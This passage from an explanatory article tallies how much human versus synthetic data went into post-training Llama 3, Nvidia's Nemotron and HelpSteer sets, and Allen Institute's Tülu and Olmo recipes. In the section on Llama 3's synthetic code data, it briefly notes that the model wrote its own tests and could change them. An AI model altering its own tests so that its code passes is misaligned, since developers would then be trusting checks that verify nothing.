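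The paper's percentages, such as the 5.19% of comparisons that were multilingual, can't be applied to the model card's total of 10 million, even if all 10 million were comparisons, because the two documents describe different models. The card covers the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models from April, which Meta intended for use in English. The paper covers the Llama 3.1 models from July, which include a 405-billion-parameter model and can answer in at least eight languages. The paper also doesn't show how many comparisons Meta added between April and July.

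The total number of SFT examples also can't be calculated from the synthetic code data. The Llama team generated over 2.7 million synthetic code examples for SFT, and code makes up 14.89% of the SFT examples. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 18 million, but the final mix repeats some high-quality sources several times and uses only part of others. The code category also includes examples from other sources, and the 2.7 million may cover data that the team used in different rounds.

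A category's share also depends on whether the developer counts examples or tokens. Long-context examples are only 0.11% of Llama 3's SFT examples, but they average over 38,000 tokens each, so they make up about 5% of the tokens. Most of those tokens are the long input document, so the 5% is a poor measure of how much people wrote.

### Who wrote the answers for Llama 3

People wrote the answers in Llama 2's SFT data. For Llama 3.1, the Llama team wrote that "most of our training data is model-generated". The team names three main sources for its SFT data: prompts from human annotators with answers chosen by rejection sampling, synthetic data for particular skills, and small amounts of human-curated data.

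Rejection sampling did the most to replace human-written answers to ordinary requests. For each prompt from the annotation work, the latest model generated between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model selected one. With 1,000 prompts and 30 answers each, the model would generate 30,000 answers, and training would use 1,000 of them. People would supply the prompts and the earlier comparisons used to train the reward model. A developer can then use the reward model to select any number of answers without collecting more comparisons.

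Touvron and colleagues had already used this method for Llama 2. They used it alone for most of their RLHF rounds and added PPO only at the end. Only the largest model generated answers, and the smaller models trained on the ones that the reward model chose. At first, each new version trained only on answers from the previous round. The third version got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems, and the team fixed this by also including the best answers from all earlier rounds. The count of 27,540 excludes these answers because no annotator wrote them.

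The Llama team then filtered the selected answers for Llama 3 automatically, keeping an example if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it the maximum score for quality. The team also removed near-duplicates and favored harder examples. Human annotators judged pairs of similar responses too, but the team used only pairs with a clear winner for preference training.

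#### Code

For code, Meta replaced many of the human answers with examples from its own models. The Llama team acknowledges in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the model's coding problems, but synthetic data was cheaper, easier to scale and not limited by the annotators' expertise. Meta generated 2.7 million synthetic examples using three methods.

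About a million are dialogues that the team checked by running code. A model wrote a programming problem inspired by a random snippet of real code, then a solution and tests for it. If the solution failed, the model was given the error message and tried again. The team kept only dialogues that passed every check, and about 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but corrected in a later attempt. This process can catch mistakes without a human reviewer, although the model also wrote the tests and could change them.

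Another 1.2 million examples cover tasks such as explaining or documenting code, which are harder to check by running a program. For these, the model wrote an explanation of existing code and then tried to recreate the code from the explanation alone. The team kept the examples that the model rated closest to the original. The remaining half million or so presumably came from the third method, in which a model translated programs from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP.

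#### Other languages

Human annotations make up 2.4% of the multilingual SFT data, which is the clearest figure for the human share. The other sources are data from other language tasks (44.2%), translated reasoning problems (34.6%), and answers from rejection sampling (18.8%).

The 2.4% is the share of annotations that people made specifically for Llama 3. Linguists and native speakers provided mostly open-ended prompts, so the share is not a count of written answers. The 18.8% from rejection sampling also started with prompts from people, so 21.2% of the data had some new human input. The 44.2% includes exam questions and translated texts that people wrote for other purposes and Meta converted into conversations. People therefore wrote considerably more than 2.4% of the underlying text.

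Multilingual examples are only 3.01% of the whole SFT mix, so these annotations would be about 0.07% of it. The paper doesn't give the human share for the other categories.

#### Math, long documents and tools

For math, people wrote some of the problems, targeting skills where the Llama team had found the model did badly. The model then wrote step-by-step solutions, and the team discarded those with the wrong final answer. These problems would count as human prompts but not as human demonstrations. For very long documents, the team relied mainly on synthetic data because people take too long to read them. Making this data 0.1% of the training mix gave the best balance between long and short tasks.

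Tool use is an exception, because the Llama team relied on human annotations and preferences to teach the model to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and a math engine. The team started with synthetic examples so that annotators would have less to correct. It skipped rejection sampling, which hadn't improved results on its tool benchmarks.

A model that uses a tool often writes several messages in response to one request, for example a search query followed by an answer based on the results. For Llama 3's tool-use data, annotators compared two versions of each message and, if both had major problems, edited one. The chosen or edited message was added to the conversation before the next comparison. Annotators couldn't rank or edit what the tool returned. A task with five tool calls and a final answer can therefore produce six preferences, while an ordinary chat turn produces one.

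## 2023 to 2026: Nvidia's Nemotron models and the HelpSteer datasets

The chipmaker Nvidia paid people to judge model responses so that it could train its own language models, called Nemotron. It released the judgments as a series of datasets called HelpSteer. Anyone can download these datasets and compare them with Nvidia's papers, whereas people outside Meta can't break down the 10 million examples reported on the Llama 3 model card. Nvidia's papers also report how many people judged each response and which judgments the company discarded.

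Five papers describe the data. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had one person score each response, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had several. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons between the HelpSteer2 responses. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected written feedback and edits, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected comparisons of the HelpSteer3 responses.

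| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | People per item | Annotators | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 10,459 | 37,120 | 1 | About 200, all in the US | English |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 21,362 | 3 to 5 | About 1,000, all in the US | English |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 18,250 | 3 to 5 | Same as HelpSteer2 | English |
| HelpSteer3 feedback | About 40,800 | 81,642 | 3 to 5 | Over 7,000 in more than 80 countries | English and 13 others |
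| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 80,952 | 3 to 5 | Over 6,400 in 77 countries or regions | English and 13 others |

### One rater per response in 2023

Scale AI wrote about half of the HelpSteer prompts, and the rest came from templates. An Nvidia model wrote four responses to each prompt, 41,836 in all, and 37,120 of them passed the quality checks. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At five scores each, the 37,120 responses have 185,600 scores. The paper's headline figure of 37,000 samples counts responses, not scores.

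Wang and colleagues preferred ratings to comparisons because the annotation work grows in proportion to the number of responses, not the number of pairs.

Their paper also lists Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data at 337,700 conversations, about twice the 160,000 comparisons usually given for it, presumably because each comparison contains two conversations that differ in the final response.

### How 10,681 pairs became 320,430 scores

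For HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, Nvidia took over 95% of the prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. It removed non-English prompts and prompts with code, which it didn't expect its annotators to be able to judge. Each prompt got two responses from different sources. Scale AI's annotators wrote about 1,260 of the responses (5.9%).

Three people scored both responses to each prompt. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people scored the responses. An average of 3.41 people scored each sample, and Nvidia kept the scores of the three who agreed most.

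| What the developer counts | How it adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | One per prompt | 10,681 |
| Responses | 10,681 × 2 | 21,362 |
| Times a person judged a pair | 10,681 × 3 | 32,043 |
| Times a person judged a response | 21,362 × 3 | 64,086 |
| Individual scores | 64,086 × 5 | 320,430 |

Nvidia therefore kept 30 human scores for each pair. Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of the samples because the raters still disagreed by more than two points, and they estimate that about half of all annotations never reached the dataset. If they mean half of the individual scores, people entered roughly 640,000. Dropping extra raters and disputed samples would account for the loss of only about a fifth of all annotations. Other checks, such as discarding the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with everyone else, probably removed much of the rest.

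The count of 320,430 scores exaggerates the effort in a different way, because someone who has read a response can fill in its five scores quickly. The scores also overlap, with a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness. The fairest match for a count of comparisons is the 32,043 times a person judged a pair. Llama 2's 1,418,091 comparisons are about 44 times that number, assuming one annotator made each, and about 133 times the number of pairs, 10,681.

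The number of prompts also varies slightly between papers. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which reuses the dataset to test whether models can adapt to different preferences, reports 10,679.

### What Nvidia dropped when annotators disagreed

After scoring both responses, the HelpSteer2 annotators chose the better one, marked how much better it was on a three-step scale, and explained why in writing. They could mark both responses as invalid but couldn't call a tie. Nvidia left this data out of the June 2024 release and held it until October because it lacked the resources to test its value, so even the count of 320,430 scores excludes about three preference choices per pair.

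Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preference scores for each task and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. They filtered out 10% of the tasks because even those three scores were too far apart. For example, if four people gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favor the first response, the three closest scores would be −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so they would remove the task.

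Of the 9,125 remaining pairs, 22% had an average preference that rounded to zero. Removing these ties left 7,118 pairs for training and validation. If two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average is −1/3, so the pair counts as a tie despite the 2–1 majority.

For DPO, Nvidia instead derived 7,221 training pairs from the earlier helpfulness scores. This conversion loses some preferences, because annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where two had the same helpfulness score. In early experiments, reward models trained on converted pairs were comparatively weak.

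Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 for the raw choices to 0.843 after filtering and 0.878 after ties were also removed. Some of this rise is automatic, because deleting judgments that disagree raises agreement among the rest. Filtering can remove mistakes, but it can also remove prompts on which sensible people differ, so a reward model trained on the filtered data learns mostly from clear cases.

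### HelpSteer3 and the same 40,000 pairs

For HelpSteer3, three to five people wrote comments on how helpful each response was. The dataset keeps three comments for each of 81,642 responses, or about 245,000 comments averaging 438 characters. At four characters per token, that is roughly 27 million tokens of human writing, more than 40 times as much as the answers in InstructGPT's demonstrations.

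Other annotators then used the comments to rewrite 14,461 of the responses. Wang and colleagues skipped responses that most annotators had found perfect, which needed no changes, or useless, which needed a complete rewrite. In training, they showed the model the comments in every possible order, so one edit with three comments became six examples. They also built a small set of edit preferences from 3,274 responses, which pairs a good edit with a bad one. In half of these pairs, the bad edit is the original response, unchanged.

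The 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference use the same prompts and responses as the feedback. Halving the number of responses with feedback in each category gives the number of pairs, which can be checked against the comparisons:

| Category | Responses with feedback | Pairs (half) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 37,276 | 18,638 | 18,638 |
| Science and math | 9,836 | 4,918 | 4,918 |
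| Code | 18,404 | 9,202 | 8,857 |
| Multilingual | 16,126 | 8,063 | 8,063 |

The counts match exactly in three categories, and code has 345 fewer comparisons. Adding 81,642 and 40,476 to get 122,118 "annotated examples" would count nearly all the text twice, though the comments and the choices are separate human work.

Wang and colleagues again kept three choices per pair, so the 40,476 comparisons represent about 121,000 human judgments. The total includes ties, which they didn't use to train reward models. They again removed pairs with a spread of more than two points, along with any pair that at least one annotator had marked invalid. Their description of this filter doesn't include the share of pairs it removed.

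Over 6,400 people made those choices, an average of about 19 retained judgments each, compared with about 1,280 rankings per contractor for InstructGPT. Nvidia required science annotators to have a relevant degree, code annotators to have software engineering experience, and multilingual annotators to be fluent in the language. The code covers 14 programming languages, with Python at 38%. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual pairs.

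Scale AI recruited the annotators for the English categories, and the company Translated recruited them for the multilingual one. Scale AI's annotators tended to strongly prefer one response, while ratings from Translated's annotators clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. A rating of "slightly better" may therefore not mean the same thing from both vendors.

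### The 20,000 human examples behind Nemotron-4 340B

In its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia writes that it relied on "only approximately 20K human-annotated data" for post-training. It used 10,000 of these for SFT and the 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs for the reward model and preference training. Over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training was synthetic.

The sizes of the training stages are consistent with that share. Nvidia used about 800,000 examples for a first round of SFT on code, 200,000 for general SFT, 160,000 for DPO, and 300,000 for a DPO variant that also accounts for how much better the chosen response is. The 20,000 human examples are 1.4% of this 1.46 million total. But more than half of the total is synthetic code, and without it the human share would be about 3%. If all 10,000 human SFT examples went into the general stage, they made up 5% of it.

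The 20,000 also mixes units. Each HelpSteer2 item represents 30 retained scores, while Nvidia doesn't say what counts as one of the 10,000 SFT items, which could be a single answer or a whole conversation. The figure doesn't seem to include several public datasets Nvidia reused, such as PRM800K, in which people marked the individual steps of math solutions. It is best read as the human data Nvidia collected for the project, excluding evaluation, in which trained annotators rated responses to 136 prompts.

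HelpSteer2 has only 10,000 pairs, but it influenced far more of the training than that number suggests. Nvidia trained a reward model on those pairs, used it to discard weak synthetic conversations from the SFT data, and then used it to pick the winner in most of the synthetic preference pairs. The last stage had 300,000 pairs, about 30 for each pair that people had scored. In early versions of the data, an ordinary language model picked the winners, but when the two responses were hard to tell apart, it was right only 54% of the time, compared with 87% for the reward model.

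### 10,000 careful pairs against 160,000 comparisons

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a small dataset with several ratings per response could beat much larger ones. They trained the base model Llama 3 70B as a reward model on each of four human-annotated datasets, including Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. They then scored each reward model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must give the better of two responses the higher score. A model's overall score is the average of its accuracies on ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

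| Training data | Size | Overall | Ordinary chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% |
| Open Assistant | Over 160,000 messages | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Over 160,000 comparisons | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% |
| HelpSteer | 37,120 responses | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% |

HelpSteer2 scored almost 10 points higher overall. Anthropic's data did better in ordinary chat, where one response is clearly bad. HelpSteer2's biggest lead was in hard chat, where the reward model has to tell a good response from a great one. With Nvidia's own 340-billion-parameter model as the base, a reward model trained on the same 10,681 pairs scored 92.0%, the highest on the benchmark at the time.

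This is good evidence that a small dataset can beat a large one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of careful rating. HelpSteer2's responses came from newer, stronger models and were three times as long as HelpSteer's. Wang and colleagues also credit the five separate scores, which let a reward model distinguish length from quality. The original HelpSteer had the same five scores and came last, which suggests that the extra raters or the better responses mattered more. But the prompts had also changed, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

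Wang and colleagues also claim that the chatbots they trained with this data matched or beat Llama 3's chat model with about 1% as many examples. Theirs used 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs and 100,000 SFT samples, while Llama 3's used 10 million examples. But about 93% of the SFT samples were synthetic, mostly from an earlier version of Nemotron-4 340B, so the human share was much smaller and the chatbots also benefited from the larger model's training. On Arena Hard, a test with difficult user requests, the model scored 39.6 after SFT alone and 41.8 after DPO on HelpSteer2, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. An SFT model trained only on Open Assistant scored 9.8. As Wang and colleagues point out, most of the success therefore came from the synthetic conversations.

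### What later work found

By October 2024, Wang and colleagues had trained an even better reward model on the same prompts and responses by combining the scores with the new comparisons. It reached 94.1% on RewardBench. They started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, so the result also depends partly on human data that Nvidia didn't collect.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models. Top scores had passed 95%, and some of its test items could be solved by noticing how the answers were formatted. GPT-4 had also picked the winner in some of the hard chat items, which favored reward models trained on its judgments. They switched to RM-Bench, in which the two responses come from the same model and can differ by a single wrong word. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on different parts of their data:

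| Training data | Comparisons, including ties | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% |
| HelpSteer3, English categories | 32,413 | 79.9% |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 40,476 | 78.5% |
| HelpSteer3, science and math only | 4,918 | 78.4% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% |
| HelpSteer3, code only | 8,857 | 73.5% |

Here too, larger datasets did not reliably give better results. The 4,918 science and math comparisons did as well as all 40,476, and the multilingual comparisons, about a fifth of the total, did better than the full set. HelpSteer2-Preference also beat two newer collections that combine several public datasets, Skywork (73.6%) and INF-ORM (76.3%). This supports the earlier finding that a small, carefully rated set can compete, although the new test didn't include Anthropic's data or Open Assistant.

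The ranking changed when they used the reward models to train chatbots. The reward model trained on the English categories raised Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard. The multilingual one, which had topped RM-Bench, raised it only to 69.8, and the reward model from the HelpSteer2 work raised it to 80.7. So the larger English dataset produced the better chatbot, at least on a test in English, even though its reward model scored lower on RM-Bench.

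### Llama-Nemotron and Nemotron 3

Nvidia built some Nemotron models by training Meta's Llama further. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, it used the reward model from HelpSteer2 to improve a chat model, and the resulting model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard. The human data Nvidia disclosed for this step is the HelpSteer2 set. Meta had already trained Llama on its own human data, so the HelpSteer2 pairs are only the most recent part of the human data behind the finished model.

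*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes three kinds of post-training for Nemotron 3, which Nvidia trained itself: SFT, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and RLHF. The RLHF step uses a generative reward model, which writes a critique of a response before scoring it. Seven months earlier, Wang and colleagues had trained such models on HelpSteer3-Preference and found them more accurate, but considered them much less practical for RLHF because each judgment took over 100 times as much computation. Nvidia evidently decided that the accuracy justified the extra computation.

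The report's introduction gives the amount of pretraining text, 25 trillion tokens, but no count of human annotations. Nvidia released the generative reward model and its new SFT and reinforcement learning datasets. The introduction doesn't name the reward model's training data, though HelpSteer3-Preference is an obvious candidate for the human part.

Two larger models followed in 2026, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) in April and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) in June. With Ultra, Nvidia again released the reward model, along with the collection Nemotron-Posttraining-v3, which it describes as data for improving "agentic, reasoning, and general model capabilities". The description doesn't specify who produced the data, so the number of rows can't be used to measure human work as it can for HelpSteer2.

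*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports that, before post-training, Nvidia trained both models on 1 trillion tokens to imitate the next-larger Nemotron 3 model. If that larger model had already been post-trained, some of the human judgments behind it would have influenced the new models without appearing in any count of their own data.

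## 2023 to 2025: Tülu and other open recipes built mostly on synthetic data

Most groups that publish all their training data have had less to spend than Nvidia, which could pay for about 20,000 human examples for Nemotron-4 340B. Since 2023 these groups have trained chatbots on human data that others had already released, plus a growing amount of synthetic data. Anyone can check the totals by downloading the datasets and counting the rows, but it takes more effort to work out how much of the text was written by people.

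### The small human-written sets of 2023

Several early open datasets were written entirely by people. Employees of Databricks, a data-management company, wrote the roughly 15,000 prompts and answers in Dolly. Expert annotators wrote No Robots, and later recipes use 9,500 of its examples. Volunteers wrote the more than 160,000 messages in OpenAssistant, but these include the users' side of each conversation, so the number of answers is much lower.

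Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the smallest set in *LIMA*, training a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on exactly 1,000 human-written pairs of prompts and answers, with no preference data. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Judging by the average lengths, those 200 contain about 75,000 tokens, a tenth of the dataset.

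Zhou and colleagues used the model to argue for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it the style and format of its answers. If so, a small set of consistent, well-chosen answers should be enough.

The LIMA paper tested this on 300 prompts by asking crowdworkers to compare LIMA's answers with those of five other models. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than that of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF 65% of the time. They also usually preferred LIMA's answers to those of a model trained on 52,000 synthetic examples. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, using up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data didn't improve the answers, but filtering the data for quality did.

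These results support the hypothesis for ordinary chat, but the 43% includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that writing such careful examples is hard to scale. The evaluation needed at least 1,500 human judgments (300 prompts × 5 other models), more than the number of training examples.

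Later work suggests that the conclusion doesn't extend to every skill. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained models on increasing portions of a dataset almost a thousand times the size of LIMA's. Average scores rose up to the full dataset, with large gains in grade-school math, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell. The added data covered many skills, while Zhou and colleagues had added more of the same kind of forum answer. Both results can be true if a model can learn a consistent tone from a few examples but needs many more to improve at math.

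### From Tülu 1 to Tülu 3

Tülu is a series of chatbots from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. Yizhong Wang's *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025) describes the series as the result of a systematic study of how open instruction datasets affect a model's abilities. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Lambert said that Tülu 1 combined the popular datasets of 2023. Tülu 2 then showed that DPO also worked on a model with 70 billion parameters.

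Both versions used OpenAssistant and FLAN v2, a large compilation of older language-processing tasks, and Tülu 3 reused both datasets. The team released Tülu 3 in November 2024 with its weights, data and code. Tülu 3 started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models, so the team could compare its post-training directly with Meta's.

The SFT dataset contains 939,344 examples from 19 sources. The table groups them by who wrote the answers.

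| Origin | Sources | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote the answers from scratch | No Robots (9,500), OpenAssistant (7,132), fixed answers by the team (240) | 16,872 | 1.8% |
| People wrote or edited the answers | Aya | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Older benchmark tasks with existing answers | FLAN v2 | 89,982 | 9.6% |
| Users wrote the prompts and GPT-4 answered | WildChat | 100,000 | 10.6% |
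| Tasks on scientific papers and tables | SciRIFF, TableGPT | 15,000 | 1.6% |
| New synthetic math, code and instruction tasks | Five "Persona" sets | 284,919 | 30.3% |
| Existing math and code sets, mostly with model-written solutions | OpenMathInstruct 2, NuminaMath-TIR, Evol CodeAlpaca | 221,588 | 23.6% |
| Safety and refusals, mostly synthetic | CoCoNot, WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix | 110,983 | 11.8% |

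The human share is 1.8% (16,872 examples) if it includes only answers that people wrote from scratch for a chatbot to imitate. It rises to 22.0% (206,854 examples) if it includes every example with an answer that came from human work, which adds Aya and FLAN v2.

Aya, a multilingual collection organized by the company Cohere, accounts for almost half of the loose total. Without it, the loose share would be only 11.4%. Fluent speakers wrote some of Aya's examples and edited others that already existed, so only some of the 100,000 examples should count under the strict definition. Lambert said on the podcast that the team added Aya because Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, gets many requests in languages other than English. The team's own tests didn't measure multilingual ability.

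FLAN v2 contains a different kind of human work. For example, a person might have labeled a film review as positive for a benchmark, and years later a template turned the review and label into a question with a one-word answer. This shows a model very little about how to write a helpful response.

The 100,000 WildChat conversations fit neither definition, because users wrote the prompts but GPT-4 wrote the answers. Including them would raise the share to 32.7%, but that figure would measure examples with some human input rather than answers written by people.

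These shares don't measure how much annotation the team collected for Tülu 3. The only answers that Lambert and colleagues describe writing themselves are the fixed ones, which cover 24 prompts, each repeated ten times to make 240 examples. The team also wrote 33 sample instructions with checkable requirements, such as a set number of paragraphs, and used GPT-4o to turn them into 29,980 new examples. To vary the results, the team asked the model to write from the perspectives of characters drawn from a collection of about 250,000.

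The team also measured what some of the data contributed by removing one part at a time. Without WildChat, the average score fell from 60.1 to 58.9. Without the Persona sets, it fell to 58.6, and the score for following precise instructions dropped from 72.8 to about 54. The team didn't test removing No Robots or OpenAssistant, so it is unclear whether the 1.8% affected the scores more than its size would suggest.

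### GPT-4o as the annotator

Tülu 3's preference data contains 354,192 pairs, about five times the 64,832 comparisons that people made for OpenAI's summarization work, but a model judge or a rule chose the winner in nearly all of them. The process, which the team adapted from an earlier dataset called UltraFeedback, works like this:

1. The team selects a prompt, often one from the SFT data.
2. Four models, drawn from a pool of different sizes and families, each write a response. For some prompts, one of the four is the Tülu model itself.
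3. GPT-4o rates each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. A program averages the four ratings for each response. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and the program picks the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

Each pair therefore has 16 model ratings, compared with the 30 human scores Nvidia kept for each HelpSteer2 pair. If every pair outside the Persona set went through this process, it produced about 5.3 million model ratings.

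The 19,890 Persona pairs didn't need a judge to pick the better response. The team started with a request that included specific requirements and had GPT-4o loosen one of them, for example by dropping a length limit. A response to the looser request would probably break the original requirement, so the team used it as the rejected response.

The choice of judge had little effect. The team had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a chatbot on each set of labels. The average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The team chose GPT-4o partly for its price and speed.

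The team also tested whether derived pairs can replace new prompts. It expanded UltraFeedback from about 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming more pairs from the same four responses to each prompt. Models trained on the larger dataset performed about the same on average and slightly worse on some tests, while adding new prompts improved performance. This is direct evidence that a total that includes derived pairs can overstate how much a model learns from the data, at least in training with DPO.

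### Why the team bought no comparisons

Cost was the main obstacle to collecting human preference data, which Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, described as "cost prohibitive" for the institute. At the roughly $5.64 per comparison implied by Lambert's estimate for Llama 2, having people label all 354,192 pairs once would have cost about $2 million. Lambert put the team at 10 to 20 people, while Llama 3 had hundreds.

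Lambert pointed out that open projects could train on the outputs of GPT-4, despite some legal uncertainty, whereas Meta had to build its own 405-billion-parameter model to produce similar data. *Tülu 3* adds that synthetic data is easier to tailor to a particular skill.

The team left Nvidia's human-annotated HelpSteer2 out of the final dataset because of licensing, not the quality of the annotations. HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT, whose users had never agreed to let developers train on their conversations.

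The team did test human preference data. A model trained on HelpSteer2 did worse than one trained on the best Tülu mixture. In another experiment, the team kept the prompts from HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref, a preference dataset from the institute's own research on dividing labels between people and AI. It used its synthetic process to generate new responses and labels for those prompts, and models trained on the new versions did better than models trained on the originals.

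The improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better annotator than a person, because the new versions replaced the responses as well as the labels, and newer models may have written better responses. UltraFeedback also improved even though its original labels were already synthetic, which supports this explanation. The first comparison is confounded by dataset size, since the Tülu mixture for the smaller model had 271,409 pairs and HelpSteer2 has about 10,000.

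*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), by researchers outside the Tülu team, found a similar gap when it used DPO to train the same model on several preference datasets. Tülu's pairs raised the model's scores on all nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, by up to 7.3 points. HelpSteer changed eight of the nine scores by less than half a point. But most questions on these tests have a single correct answer, whereas HelpSteer's annotators judged how helpful a response was to the person asking.

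Lambert and colleagues compared Tülu 3 70B with the Llama model that Nvidia had trained further, on top of Meta's post-training, using a reward model trained on HelpSteer2. Tülu had the higher average across all tests, 76.2 to 72.0. But Nvidia's model did better on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality in which a model judge compares answers to open-ended requests. It won 66.1% of the time, and Tülu won 49.8%.

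Tülu 3 also beat Meta's post-trained models on the team's tests, by 65.1 to 62.9 at 8 billion parameters and 76.2 to 74.1 at 70 billion. A small team with almost no new annotation matched a company that reported over 10 million human-annotated examples for the previous Llama release. The comparison favors Tülu, though, because the team used these tests to guide its choices, training about 1,000 small models in the process.

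### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

The institute reused the recipe for OLMo, a family of models that it also pretrained and whose pretraining data is public. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an SFT dataset adapted from Tülu 3. Because OLMo 2 wasn't built for languages other than English, the team tried removing all the multilingual data. Removing only Aya would shrink the dataset to 839,344 examples, raise the strict human share slightly to 2.0%, and lower the loose share from 22.0% to 12.7%, even though the English answers would stay the same.

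For the preference data, the team generated responses from 7- and 13-billion-parameter development versions of OLMo 2 and made a separate dataset for each size. The second dataset adds little to the cost when a model judges the responses, but using human annotators would have required paying for a second round of labeling.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes post-training that relies even less on human annotation. Most of the new preference data builds on "heuristic" pairs, in which a rule picks the winner in advance, such as preferring a stronger model's response to a weaker model's. The team added pairs labeled by a GPT judge and synthetic multi-turn conversations. It also adjusted the data to favor shorter responses, because automatic preference data is often biased toward long-winded ones.

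The SFT data also grew. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples. OpenAssistant supplied 7,132 of them, the same number as in Tülu 3, so its share fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. The number of examples from WildChat, which contains real users' prompts, tripled to 302,406.

Published totals for Olmo 3's preference data conflict, even though the dataset is public. *Alignment Pretraining* gives 150,000 pairs. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports keeping about 209,000 pairs, or 80% of the same dataset, after filtering, which implies an original total of about 261,000. The papers may have used different releases, or one may have repeated a figure for only part of the data. Readers can settle the question by counting the rows in the published file.

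### What the same budget buys from people and models

Lambert and colleagues compared datasets without matching their cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data under the same budget. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5), first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO on the full pairs.

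They didn't hire annotators to produce the human data. They used existing datasets and assumed a price of $1.30 per comparison, based on what Anthropic had paid crowdworkers for an earlier project. The synthetic data came from a small model that wrote conversations with two possible final responses, and a larger one that picked the winner. The synthetic pairs cost about one cent each for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries, so the same money bought over 100 times as many helpfulness pairs:

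| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

Nearly all the synthetic budget went to judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost about $16, while choosing the winners cost $1,053 because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. Each synthetic comparison in this study is therefore the majority of 32 votes.

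Banerjee and colleagues measured quality by having another model compare each chatbot's responses with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains with the first few hundred dollars of the budget, then stopped improving or got worse. Olmo 3's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000.

The human datasets behaved very differently from one another:

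- **HelpSteer3** barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.
- **Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data** did worse than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from the same collection.
- **Stanford Human Preferences** left all three models worse than with no training at all. It derives its preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, which reward jokes and visibility as well as useful advice. Stricter filtering didn't fix the problem.

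The result for Anthropic's data is uncertain because the main text describes training on it, but according to the appendix, it was used only for evaluation and as a model for the synthetic conversations.

On summaries, the human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 work never matched synthetic data. With Llama, the best win rate was 59% for human data and 72% for synthetic data. Small amounts of human data cut Qwen's win rate from 41% to 20%, though it rose to 53% with 12,000 comparisons. Spending 95% to 99% of $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data generally gave worse results than using only the better of the two.

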